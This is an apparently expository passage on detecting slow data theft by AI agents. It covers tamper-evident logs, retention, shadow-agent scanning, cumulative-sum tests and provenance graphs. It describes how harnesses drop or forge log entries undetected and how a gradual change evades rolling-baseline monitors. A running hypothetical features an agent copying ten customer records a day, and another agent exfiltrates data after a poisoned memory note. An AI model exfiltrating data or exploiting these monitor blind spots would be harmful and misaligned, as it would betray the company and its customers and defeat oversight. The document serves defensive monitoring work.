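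The agent should have no permission to write to this storage. In AGTP-LOG, a draft from the IETF (2026), the platform that runs the log signs each entry with a key the agent does not have. This protects the log from the agent but not from the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust an operator that runs the log within its own systems. An administrator who controls both the log and the saved hashes could replace both, so another organisation should hold some of the copies.

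Hash chains are inconvenient when an outside auditor needs to check only one entry, since the auditor may have to recompute a long stretch of the log. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value called the root remains. A million records need 20 levels. To check one record, an auditor needs the record, the root and one neighbouring hash from each level. At 32 bytes per hash, the neighbouring hashes take up 640 bytes, and the company doesn't have to reveal other customers' records. The public logs of website certificates use this structure. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

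### What an intact log leaves unproved

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed an entry since the recorder wrote it. The entry could still have been false from the start, or the recorder could have left out other actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain would reveal false records written by a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the model and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness was made to leave out a reply from the model, and in another 14 to add a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed the check all 28 times.

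Logs can also lose actions without anyone tampering with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies, for example because they contained several tool calls at once. It recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, and the resulting logs looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records and gave the originals and the altered copies to AI models and people. One model flagged 49 percent of the altered copies and 5 percent of the originals. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered copies but also 42 percent of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37 percent of the altered copies and 10 percent of the originals.

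A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues had a separate system log the traffic between the harness and the model, then compared the two logs in both directions. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the experiment doesn't show what it would take to match two logs of a million actions a day. Few companies get a second record from their software by default. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

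Zhao gives a short proof that better analysis can't replace the second record. If a person approved every email an agent sent in March, the agent's log would be the same as if it had also sent an unapproved email and left it out. Any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't safely confirm that a person approved every email. Disproving the claim is easier because it takes only one genuine email without a permission, provided the log of permissions is complete.

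In another of Zhao's cases, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The two logs aren't enough to determine which happened. The gateway would also have needed to record which program sent the email.

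The customer-records company could match its agents' log against the database's own log. This could reveal reads made with a stolen key, missing log entries, and tool calls that failed or never took place. But if the agent steals ten records a day through its normal tool, the two logs agree, so matching them would not reveal the theft. It would still make the count of 210 reads a day reliable enough to compare with the baseline.

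### How long to keep the log

The company's fleet performs a million actions a day. At 2 kilobytes per action, the log grows by 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a large laptop drive. The table shows how much of the 120-day campaign the log still covers if the company discovers the campaign on its last day or 60 days later.

| Log kept for | Storage | Campaign days left, found on day 120 | Campaign days left, found 60 days later |
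|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 GB | 30 | 0 |
| 90 days | 180 GB | 90 | 30 |
| 180 days | 360 GB | 120 | 120 |
| 365 days | 730 GB | 120 | 120 |

With a 30-day limit, the company would find at most 300 of the 1,200 stolen records. It would also have no normal activity to compare them with, because every surviving day would fall within the campaign. A 90-day log would also lack normal activity if the company found the campaign on the campaign's last day. A 180-day log would include 60 days from before the campaign, and a one-year log would include 245. Whatever the limit, the company has to suspend deletion as soon as someone opens a case, or it will lose another day of evidence every night.

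Keeping logs for a year may still be too short. The insider frauds that Cummings and colleagues studied took almost 32 months on average to detect. Storing the fields in the sample record for that long would take about 2 terabytes, which is affordable. Storing the text the model received may not be. If the company also saved an average of 50 kilobytes of text per action, it would need about 18 terabytes a year.

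The company can keep different data for different periods. For example, it could delete message text after 90 days, keep the main fields for two years and keep daily totals for longer. One 200-byte row per agent per day takes only about 150 megabytes a year. Old totals could show that an agent had read too many records three years earlier, but not whose records they were.

Legal minimums are a poor guide to what an investigation needs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. An amending regulation of July 2026 set these dates, so the August 2026 date in Sharif's draft is outdated.

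Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Sharif attributes this minimum to Article 12 and recommends 12 months. Six months of logs would cover the whole 120-day campaign only if the company discovered it within about two months of its end. The customer-service agents in the example probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the rule wouldn't apply to them. The IETF's July draft requires durable, tamper-evident logs but lets each organisation decide how long to keep them.

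In 2021, Memorandum M-21-31 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget required US federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for longer: 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper archives. For the example company, 30 months of logs would take up about 1.8 terabytes. The memorandum does not bind private companies, and it predates today's AI agents.

### Privacy and missing records

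A long log is itself worth stealing, because it records what employees asked their agents to do and which customers dealt with the company. A thief could copy the log slowly, just as they could copy customer data. OpenTelemetry warns that message text is likely to contain personal data. Storing a customer ID instead of the contents of the customer's record reduces the damage if the log is stolen, and the ID is usually enough to trace a theft.

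The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. Erasing a record would normally break the hash chain. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted record with a tombstone, a marker that contains the original hash, so that the next link still has something to match. However, anyone who can create tombstones can remove incriminating records and the chain will still pass verification, so the company has to log and review deletions as well.

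*aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents of each row and calculates the chain from a hash of the contents and the decision, rather than from the encrypted data. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents, keeps the row and records the erasure as a new entry in the chain. The company can still verify the chain and prove that a decision took place, but neither it nor an investigator can recover the details.

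Chan and colleagues note that the company serving an agent has access to its inputs but may choose not to store them, to respect users' privacy. Some model vendors offer business customers terms under which the vendor does not keep prompts and responses. The vendor then has little information for connecting a customer's sessions months later, and only the customer's own log can supply the rest. If the customer is the abuser, that log may be false or missing. A model running on the abuser's own computer leaves no vendor records, although the databases and services it contacts can still log its requests.

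### Unregistered agents

The company also can't collect logs from agents it doesn't know about. An employee may install a coding agent or write a short script that calls a model, and either will act with the employee's access. The agent's requests to the customer database look like the employee's.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built an open-source detector for Windows computers. They argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent, because an ordinary program can have the same pattern of connections and commands. Their detector therefore also checks the service a program contacts against a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It combines the result with other evidence, such as configuration files, installed software and whether the program runs commands.

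Canale and Soulis tested the detector on 12 artificial agents, 9 harmless workloads and 3 AI components that were not agents, repeating the test five times. Three of the harmless programs were exact copies of test agents, except that they contacted ordinary services instead of AI services. The detector flagged none of these copies, while two simple behavioural rules flagged all three. With standard user rights, the detector found each of the 12 agents in most runs. However, Canale and Soulis had corrected two of the detector's rules after earlier tests on the same cases, so the results on those cases are probably optimistic.

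The detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, one that ran inside a Linux system on the Windows machine, and one that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. Scans caught an intermittently active agent about a third of the time. Eight hourly scans would find such an agent with 96 percent probability if the scans were independent, but they may not be. Canale and Soulis found that detection depended on how the agent's schedule lined up with the scanner's, so varying the scan times would help.

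Brief activity is harder to catch. Suppose an unregistered agent runs for five seconds a day at a random time, and the detector recognises it whenever a scan happens during a run. With hourly scans, the chance of detection is one in 720 per day, or about 15 percent over 120 days. Five seconds could be enough to copy ten customer records. If the scans missed the agent, the company would have to rely on the database's log, where the reads would appear under the employee's name.

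## Measuring small, lasting changes in behaviour

With a complete log, the company can count how many customer records each agent opens per day. The copying agent averages 210 instead of 200, which is well within normal daily variation. To detect the difference, the company needs a good estimate of how many records the agent would have opened without the abuse, and a test that adds up small deviations over many days.

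### Three baselines

Dorothy Denning set out the basic method in her 1987 intrusion-detection model. A monitoring system keeps a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour and reports activity that departs from it. Denning described several ways to measure a departure. One uses the mean and standard deviation of past counts. Another treats the counts as a time series, which is better at revealing gradual shifts but takes more computation.

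An AI agent's baseline can come from its own past behaviour. This accounts for lasting differences between agents. For example, an agent that serves business customers may always open 260 records a day. The method requires a period of history that is free of abuse, and it doesn't work for an agent that started last week.

The company can also compare the agent with its peers, the agents that do the same job on the same day. If a billing error doubles the number of calls on a Monday, every agent opens more records, so none stands out. The comparison works only if the peers do the same kind of work and do not all share the fault.

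The declared task provides another baseline. Records opened for anyone other than the session's customer are extra, however busy the day was.

Different quantities suit different baselines:

| Quantity | Possible abuse | Innocent explanation | Most useful baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records opened | Copying customer data | More calls than usual | Peers on the same day |
| Records of customers other than the caller | Copying customer data | Mistyped numbers, shared accounts | Declared task |
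| Addresses or services contacted for the first time | Sending data somewhere new | A new supplier or tool | Own past |
| Refused permission requests | Testing the limits of the agent's access | A faulty update | Own past and peers |
| Data sent out, relative to what the task required | Hiding copies in ordinary replies | Customers who ask for their full history | Declared task |

The table leaves out the time of day, which is a common signal for human staff. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked three experts which signs would distinguish an AI system acting on its own from one that a person directs. All three doubted that timing would work. One pointed out that attackers had long ago learned to randomise it. Another expected a rogue AI to work during office hours. The third thought an AI might not need to disguise its timing, because an agent without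 a deadline could divide a large job into steps with ordinary timing.

The same experts considered output the most reliable sign, especially when it was out of proportion to the task. They mostly had extreme cases in mind, such as an agent that disguises an entire codebase when a person would have disguised one function. An agent that copies ten records a day exceeds its task only slightly, so the company would still have to add up the excess. The ratings are also the judgement of three people, and nobody has tested them on real incidents.

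### Adding up small deviations

To compare agents with different baselines, the company converts each daily count into a deviation *z*:

*z*(*t*) = (records opened on day *t* − 200) / 20

Here 200 is the baseline and 20 is the standard deviation. An innocent agent has an average *z* of 0, and the copying agent has an average of 0.5. The calculations below again assume that counts are normally distributed and independent from day to day.

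The earlier alarm level of 260 records corresponds to a *z* of 3 and produces about 2.7 false alarms a day across the fleet. The copying agent has a 0.0062 probability of exceeding that level on any given day, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.0062, or about 161 days. The chance of flagging the agent at least once during the 120-day campaign is about 53 percent.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a better test for small, lasting shifts, the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. Factories use it to notice when a machine has drifted slightly out of adjustment. It keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero:

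*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*)

Each day the test adds the new deviation to a running total and subtracts a small allowance *k*. If the result is negative, the test resets the total to zero, so a quiet month does not offset later deviations. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. A good choice for *k* is half the shift the company wants to detect. Here, *k* is 0.25, or five records a day.

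| Day | Records opened | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 231 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 188 | −0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 222 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 215 | 0.75 | 1.80 |

None of these days comes close to 260 records, but the total is already rising. Over a longer period, the allowance lowers an innocent agent's total by an average of 0.25 a day, so that total stays near zero most of the time, while the copying agent's total rises by an average of 0.25 a day.

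A standard approximation gives the average number of days until an alarm:

days ≈ (e^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1) / (2*d*²), where *b* = *h* + 1.166

Here *d* is the average daily change in the total, and the 1.166 corrects for the fact that the total moves in daily jumps. With a threshold of 8, *b* is 9.166. For an innocent agent, *d* is −0.25:

(e^4.583 − 4.583 − 1) / 0.125 ≈ 738 days

With 2,000 agents, that is again about 2.7 false alarms a day. For the copying agent, *d* is +0.25:

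(e^−4.583 + 4.583 − 1) / 0.125 ≈ 29 days

The two tests differ even more if the company can tolerate only one false alarm in ten days. Each innocent agent may then cause an alarm on only one day in 20,000. The daily test therefore needs a limit of 3.89 standard deviations, or about 278 records. The copying agent has a 0.00035 probability of exceeding this limit on any given day, so the average wait for an alarm is about 2,870 days, or nearly eight years. The cumulative sum test needs a higher threshold of about 14.5, which increases its average wait to 55 days.

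| Test | False alarms, whole fleet | Average days to flag the copying agent | Records copied by then, if the copying continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, above 260 records | 2.7 a day | 161 | 1,610 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 8 | 2.7 a day | 29 | 290 |
| Daily, above 278 records | 1 in ten days | 2,870 | 28,700 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 14.5 | 1 in ten days | 55 | 550 |

The stricter threshold cuts false alarms by a factor of 27 and less than doubles the delay. This trade-off also makes it practical to track several quantities. Testing four independent quantities per agent with the threshold at 8 would produce four times as many false alarms as testing one. Raising the threshold to 10.7 would bring them back to 2.7 a day and increase the average time to detect the copying agent from 29 days to about 39.

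These figures also assume that the company knows the baseline exactly. If it estimates the baseline from 60 days of history, the typical error is 20/√60, or 2.6 records a day. If an innocent agent's baseline is estimated too low by that amount, the test raises a false alarm every 204 days on average instead of every 738. If the copying agent's baseline is estimated too high by that amount, the test takes 45 days to flag it. A longer clean history reduces this error, so it is valuable even if no investigator reads the individual entries.

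### How slow abuse can become undetectable

Over *T* days, an agent that takes *r* extra records a day takes *rT* in all. The random variation in its total also grows, but only with the square root of time, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is 20√*T*. The theft becomes visible when it exceeds some multiple *c* of this variation:

*rT* > 20*c*√*T*, which means *T* > (20*c* / *r*)²

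Halving *r* therefore quadruples the required time. At the limit of detection, the total theft *rT* equals 20*c*√*T*, so the amount someone can take unnoticed grows with the square root of time.

Suppose the company checks each agent's total once, at the end of a period, and sets *c* at 3.89, so that one innocent agent in 20,000 exceeds the limit. Making the period four times as long then only doubles what an abuser could take with an even chance of escaping detection, from about 430 records over 30 days (14 a day) to 850 over 120 days (7 a day) and 1,700 over 480 days (3.6 a day).

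The cumulative sum test follows the same pattern, but less exactly. The table shows the average delay when the company sets *k* to half the size of each shift and keeps the number of false alarms fixed.

| Extra records a day | Days to flag at 2.7 false alarms a day | Records taken | Days to flag at 1 false alarm in ten days | Records taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 16 | 330 |
| 10 | 29 | 290 | 55 | 550 |
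| 5 | 75 | 375 | 175 | 870 |
| 2.5 | 167 | 420 | 525 | 1,310 |

In this example, halving the rate makes detection take between two and just over three times as long, and this factor gets closer to four as the company allows fewer false alarms. The company also has to choose *k* before it knows the rate. A test with *k* at 0.25 and a threshold of 14.5 would take about 245 days, instead of 175, to flag an agent copying five records a day.

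A more sophisticated test on the same counts would not help much. *SafeDream* (2026), which applies the cumulative sum test to attacks spread over a conversation, cites a 1986 proof that the test achieves the shortest possible detection delay for a given false alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the same theory to measure how long a language model produces false text before a monitor reacts. It cites lower bounds on any detector's delay, which the cumulative sum test approaches as false alarms become rarer. These results apply when the behaviour before and after the change follows known distributions.

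The company can detect the copying sooner by measuring something with less random variation. The delay is roughly proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation cuts the delay to about a quarter. One such measure is the number of records an agent opens each day that do not belong to the customer it is serving. Suppose an innocent agent opens an average of four by mistake, and these mistakes occur independently. An alarm at 13 or more would produce about 0.5 false alarms a day across the fleet. The copying agent makes the same mistakes and adds ten stolen records, so it would reach 13 on about three days in four, and the company would probably catch it on the first day.

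This improvement depends on an accurate record of the task. If the person directing the agent can open a false support request for each customer, every stolen customer record will appear necessary for the task. The company should therefore take the list of requests from a system that neither the agent nor its user can edit, such as the telephone exchange.

### When normal behaviour changes

Real counts vary with the season. Suppose a sale causes every agent to open ten extra records a day for two months. The cumulative sum test would then flag each innocent agent after 29 days on average, just as it would the copying agent. Once the sale had lasted a few weeks, the company would get about 70 alarms a day. Subtracting the fleet's median change for that day from each agent's count removes most of the problem, provided the sale affects all agents equally.

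Busy days also tend to follow busy days. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, the variance of a long total is three times what it would be with independent days. The company would have to accept many more false alarms or wait about three times as long to detect the same theft. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing for a change in each value given the values before it. In the example, the company would predict each day's count from the previous day's and add up only the prediction errors.

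An agent's behaviour can change for reasons that don't apply to employees. The same paper lists the model, the retrieval system that supplies it with documents, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. A new model might check a customer's previous orders before every reply and so open 12 more records a day as soon as the vendor installs it. The company can use the model and configuration fields in the log to date such a change, then compute a new baseline. If it updates half the fleet first, it can measure the effect directly by comparing the updated agents with the others. If one agent's count rises by 22 while counts in the rest of its group rise by 12, the company still needs to explain the extra 10.

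An update can also make the test's settings obsolete. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed drift detectors on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative sum rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on another signal detected 11 of the 18 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without drift. The detectors also needed so much initial data that they could not raise an alarm until after the first change. The test covered conversations of a few dozen turns, not months of abuse, but its results are a good reason to recalibrate after every change of model.

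If a manager moves an agent to the complaints desk, the agent may legitimately open 20 more records a day and should then be compared with a different group of peers. But someone who can reassign agents could do so to hide a theft, so the company should record who made the change and keep the old baseline for comparison.

### Baselines that absorb the abuse

Many companies would avoid this work by using a rolling baseline, such as the average of the past 30 days. A rolling baseline adjusts automatically to seasonal changes, but it also adjusts to abuse. Thirty days after the copying starts, the agent's baseline has risen from 200 to 210 records, and its deviation is back to zero. Even the cumulative sum test is unlikely to detect the change. The deviation falls below the allowance of five records after about 15 days, so the expected rise in the total is only about 2, far short of a threshold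 of 8.

A gradual increase is even harder to detect. If the number of records stolen each day rises by one every ten days, a 30-day average lags behind the current daily count by only about 1.5 records. That is less than the allowance, so the abuse adds nothing to the expected total. After a year the agent is copying 36 records a day and has taken about 6,700. If the baseline were fixed before the theft began, the test would probably raise an alarm after roughly three months, when about 400 records had been taken.

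Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in a simulated group of five agents, each with its own memory, that asked one another questions about 50 topics. The answers for ten topics changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. Helm and colleagues reduced the group's behaviour to one number per step and raised an alarm when that number left its normal range. A range calculated once at the start produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned, while one recalculated from the past 200 steps produced few.

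They then made one agent give a useless fixed answer with increasing probability, up to 75 percent. When the increase took 10 steps, the rolling range exposed it clearly. When it took 800 steps, the group's behaviour stayed largely within the range, and the honest agents slowly became less accurate. In 100 repetitions that used a simpler program instead of the language model, the strictest alarm setting could barely distinguish the slow attack from normal operation.

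Helm and colleagues also proved that a rolling baseline of *w* steps can reveal a sudden, lasting shift only during the first *w* steps after it occurs. After that, the alarm rate returns to normal. In a second result, they showed that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can spread a change so thinly that the alarm rate hardly rises while the total effect stays the same. The assumptions include stable, independent behaviour when there is no attack and a cap on the total effect. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulation violates the first assumption.

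They conjecture that no monitor can adapt to all legitimate change and also detect every attacker. They have not proved this. They expect it to hold for monitors that can read tool calls or changes to an agent's memory, but they have not shown that it does. It makes sense for the example company to use both kinds of baseline. A rolling baseline can reveal sudden changes, and a fixed one, recomputed only after a recorded and approved change, can reveal slow ones. The company can also use its stored daily totals to compare this March with last March. None of these comparisons helps if the abuse began before the company computed its first baseline.

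### Insider-threat research and the CERT data

For decades, researchers have worked on the same problem with human staff, but companies rarely publish logs of real wrongdoing. Most studies therefore use the CERT data sets, which Carnegie Mellon University generated by simulating an organisation and inserting scripted malicious insiders. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version r4.2 has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities over 18 months, including 7,316 malicious activities by 70 insiders, and version r5.2 has 2,000 employees, 79.9 million activities and 99 insiders.

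In r4.2, about one activity in 4,500 is malicious, compared with one record opening in 40,000 in the example. Seven percent of the employees are malicious insiders, while the example has one bad agent in 2,000. The data sets are therefore a much easier test than a company with a single thief who steals slowly.

Studies often report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1. *ADSAGE* (2020) found that the best AUROC then reported on the CERT data, 0.99, came from a small subset and relied on knowing whether an employee would later resign. Another detector caught 86 percent of threats but also flagged 20 percent of harmless samples, which would mean 200,000 false alarms per million harmless samples.

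Recent results are better. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reduced false positives on CERT r4.2 from about 80 a day to 6 by combining evidence from behaviour, email and sequences of events. It also argues that finding the right account matters more in practice than classifying each day correctly, which suits slow abuse. The CERT data is simulated, although the paper wrongly describes it as coming from a real enterprise, so the result is not evidence that the method works outside a simulation.

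*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline affects these scores. The detector was a language model trained to predict the text of normal working days, and each day's score was how badly the model predicted its text. That text included fixed facts about each employee as well as their actions. Comparing each insider's malicious days with the same person's normal days gave an AUROC of 0.684. Counting only the errors in predicting behaviour raised it to 0.851.

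The usual AUROC calculation puts little weight on this distinction. It compares every malicious day with every normal day, and in r4.2, 99.53 percent of those pairs involve two different people. A detector can do well on such pairs by ranking certain employees as unusual, without identifying when their behaviour changed. For slow abuse, comparing days from the same person or agent is more informative.

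High scores on the CERT data may also fail to carry over to real workplaces because the simulated employees are too predictable. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) notes that most of the activity is random and of limited complexity, and that the scripted threats cover a narrow range. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the data also lack the chat threads, support tickets and code reviews found in a modern company's logs. *Chimera* (2025) reports that detectors built without realistic data often have high false positive rates and generalise poorly to other organisations.

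The best evidence from a real company comes from *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector Google has used since 2018. Kantchelian and colleagues consider the CERT data unsuitable for large organisations because real employees' harmless behaviour is far more varied, so studies on these data probably understate false alarms. Even the false-alarm rates those studies report, often around 1 percent, would be unusable at Google. A rate of only 0.1 percent on 10 million events a day would produce 10,000 alerts a day.

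Facade compares each access to a document or database with information about the employee, such as role, team and meetings, and about who normally opens that resource. It learns only from ordinary activity, using random combinations of employees and resources as examples of suspicious access. In tests with simulated attacks mixed into real logs, Facade identified attackers with a false positive rate below 0.01 percent. For single events the rate was as low as 0.0003 percent, which would mean about one false alarm a day on the example fleet's 400,000 reads.

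Facade would probably miss the copying agent, though, because it flags access that is unusual for the person, and opening any customer's record is normal for a customer-service agent. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately avoided counting volumes because they wanted to catch the theft of a single valuable document. A company therefore needs to count volumes as well as check for unusual access.

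Facade's method for reducing false alarms is also poorly suited to agents. It filters out a suspicious event if several coworkers with similar work did something similar at about the same time. Kantchelian and colleagues reason that an attacker would find it much harder to compromise several people than one. But a single fault or hidden instruction in a shared model could affect hundreds of agents, and the filter would then discard the evidence.

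### Anomaly detection on agent traces

Studies of agents themselves mostly examine traces, the sequences of tool calls and results from individual sessions. In *TraceAegis* (2025), Liu, Ruan and colleagues used past sessions to derive the normal order of tool calls and rules about which calls make sense for a given request. For example, a clinic's agent should not send a patient with foot pain to an ear specialist. They tested this method on a medical and a purchasing scenario, each with 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. The F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct, were 0.93 and 0.96. *TrajAD* (2026) instead trained a model that checks a session as it proceeds and can stop it before the next step.

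The contents of tool calls are more useful for detecting attacks than their metadata. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found that a detector given only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, had an AUROC of 0.640. The same type of detector reached 0.891 with the text of the arguments and responses. The metadata detector had scored 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared the same tasks, because it had learned which tools belonged to which task rather than what an attack looked like.

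*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples. It calculated that if only 2 percent of sessions contained an attack, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one. If one session in 2,000 contained an attack, about one in 500 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

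Their detectors also failed on unfamiliar tools and data. When none of the tools had appeared in training, the same detector's false positive rate rose from 19 to 66 percent. No detector trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, including one that had scored 0.999 on the original. That detector had apparently learned the wording of the generated examples. The token "2026" appeared in 74 percent of the harmless training traces but in fewer than 5 percent of the attacked ones.

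A language model that judges whether each action serves the user's request did much better on the new benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 without training on either data set. The model is in effect comparing each action with the declared task. At a 2 percent attack rate, however, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

These detectors score one session at a time, so their results are little help in detecting an agent that changes slightly over four months. The obvious next step is to feed the session scores into a cumulative sum test. The test needs little computation. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs it on several signals at once in about 200 microseconds per step, after learning only from healthy runs.

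Adding up small rises in a detector's scores can reveal an attack, but this depends on the detector scoring attacks higher than harmless actions. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, inserted weak malicious instructions into agent sessions, each scoring below the alarm threshold of 0.50, and added up the amounts by which the scores exceeded the normal level of about 0.43. Among sessions that copied code to an outside location, the sum separated attacks from harmless insertions with an AUROC of 0.708. Among other actions, such as downloading files, the AUROC was 0.167, worse than guessing, because the detector gave almost everything a score near 0.42. The successful test included only four attacks and six harmless cases, so the numbers are very uncertain.

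However large the sample, a sum can only amplify an existing difference between harmful and harmless actions. If a monitor gives the ten stolen reads the same scores as the other 200, adding up its average score for months won't reveal the theft, but the plain count of records still rises by ten a day.

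## Tracing cause and effect through system records

A rising count shows that an agent's behaviour has changed, but not why. To find the cause, investigators have to follow data from one program or file to the next, sometimes across weeks in which nothing unusual happened.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph represents a computer's activity as nodes joined by arrows. The nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each arrow is an event, such as a process reading a file. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* that the audit systems built into Windows and Linux can record these events.

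Suppose one of the company's agents reads a supplier's document and writes a note to its memory. Six weeks later, it sends data to an outside address because of that note. The graph would contain four events:

| Date | From | To | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Supplier's document | Agent process, first session | Read |
| 3 March | Agent process, first session | Memory file | Write |
| 14 April | Memory file | Agent process, later session | Read |
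| 14 April | Agent process, later session | Outside address | Send |

An event can depend on an earlier one if the earlier event ends at the node where the later one starts. If information flows from *u* to *v* at time *t*, the condition is:

*v*₁ = *u*₂ and *t*₁ < *t*₂

Each pair of consecutive events in the table meets this condition. The condition sets no limit on the time between events, so the 42-day gap makes no difference.

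A detector that groups events by time would need a window of at least 42 days to include all four events. At 500 logged actions a day, that window would also contain about 21,000 other actions by the same agent. In the graph, an investigator can start at the outside address and follow the arrows back to the document, a method Li and colleagues call backward tracking. Forward tracking from the document would show what else it may have influenced, including other agents that read it.

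### How UNICORN works

Backward tracking needs a suspicious event to start from, but *UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) detects patient intruders without one. It compares a machine's entire history since startup with histories recorded when the machine was running normally. Comparing the full history graphs would take too long, so UNICORN reduces each one to a small summary.

UNICORN first labels every node with basic information, such as "file". To make the label describe the node's surroundings, it then combines it with the labels of the incoming arrows and of the nodes they come from, and turns the result into a short hash that becomes the new label. After one round, a file that a process has written to has a different label from an untouched file. After another, the label also depends on whether that process had received data from the network. Han and colleagues used three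 rounds in most of their tests.

UNICORN then counts how many nodes have each label and updates this histogram as events arrive. Older entries gradually lose weight:

weight = e^(−*λ*Δ*t*)

Here Δ*t* is the entry's age, which UNICORN measures by the number of events that have followed it, and *λ* sets how fast its weight decays. An old event keeps its full weight if current activity depends on it. An intruder therefore gains little by waiting if the next step of the attack builds on the last one.

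The number of different labels keeps growing, so UNICORN compresses the histogram into a sketch, a list of fixed length, usually 2,000 values. The sketch preserves a measure of how similar two histories are:

similarity = Σ min(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) / Σ max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the shares of label *i* in the two histograms. If three labels have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent in one history and 50, 20 and 30 percent in another, the similarity is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. Two sketches match in roughly the same proportion of their positions, so UNICORN can estimate the similarity without keeping either graph in memory. In one long test it needed about 680 megabytes.

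During a training period that must be free of attacks, UNICORN takes sketches at regular intervals. It groups similar sketches into phases, such as startup and steady operation, and records the order of the phases. After training, it raises an alarm if a new sketch fits neither the current phase nor one that may follow it.

Like a fixed baseline, the model doesn't change after training, so an intruder can't gradually shift it. But administrators have to retrain it on clean data when normal behaviour changes.

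Han and colleagues first compared UNICORN with an older detector's approach on recordings of ordinary web use. UNICORN raised false alarms on 96 of 125 harmless recordings when the labels covered only immediate neighbours, but on only two with three rounds of labelling. They then used data from a two-week exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a team attacked monitored machines. They also used data from two three-day simulations of attacks through a software supplier. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

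| Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA CADETS (FreeBSD) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DARPA ClearScope (Android) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DARPA THEIA (Linux) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Supplier attack 1 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Supplier attack 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The THEIA data contained only two harmless recordings, so perfect precision on it is very weak evidence about false alarms. The supplier attacks were harder to detect partly because the simulated attacker already knew the target, whereas the DARPA attackers had to search for weaknesses, which left traces.

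None of these tests lasted for months. UNICORN would probably miss the customer-records theft, because the ten extra reads have the same surroundings as the other 200 and only slightly increase the share of a common label. It would have a better chance if the agent saved the copies somewhere new, which would create unfamiliar labels. Even then, the alarm would apply to the machine's whole history, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the cause hard to identify.

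### Known attack stages and learned models

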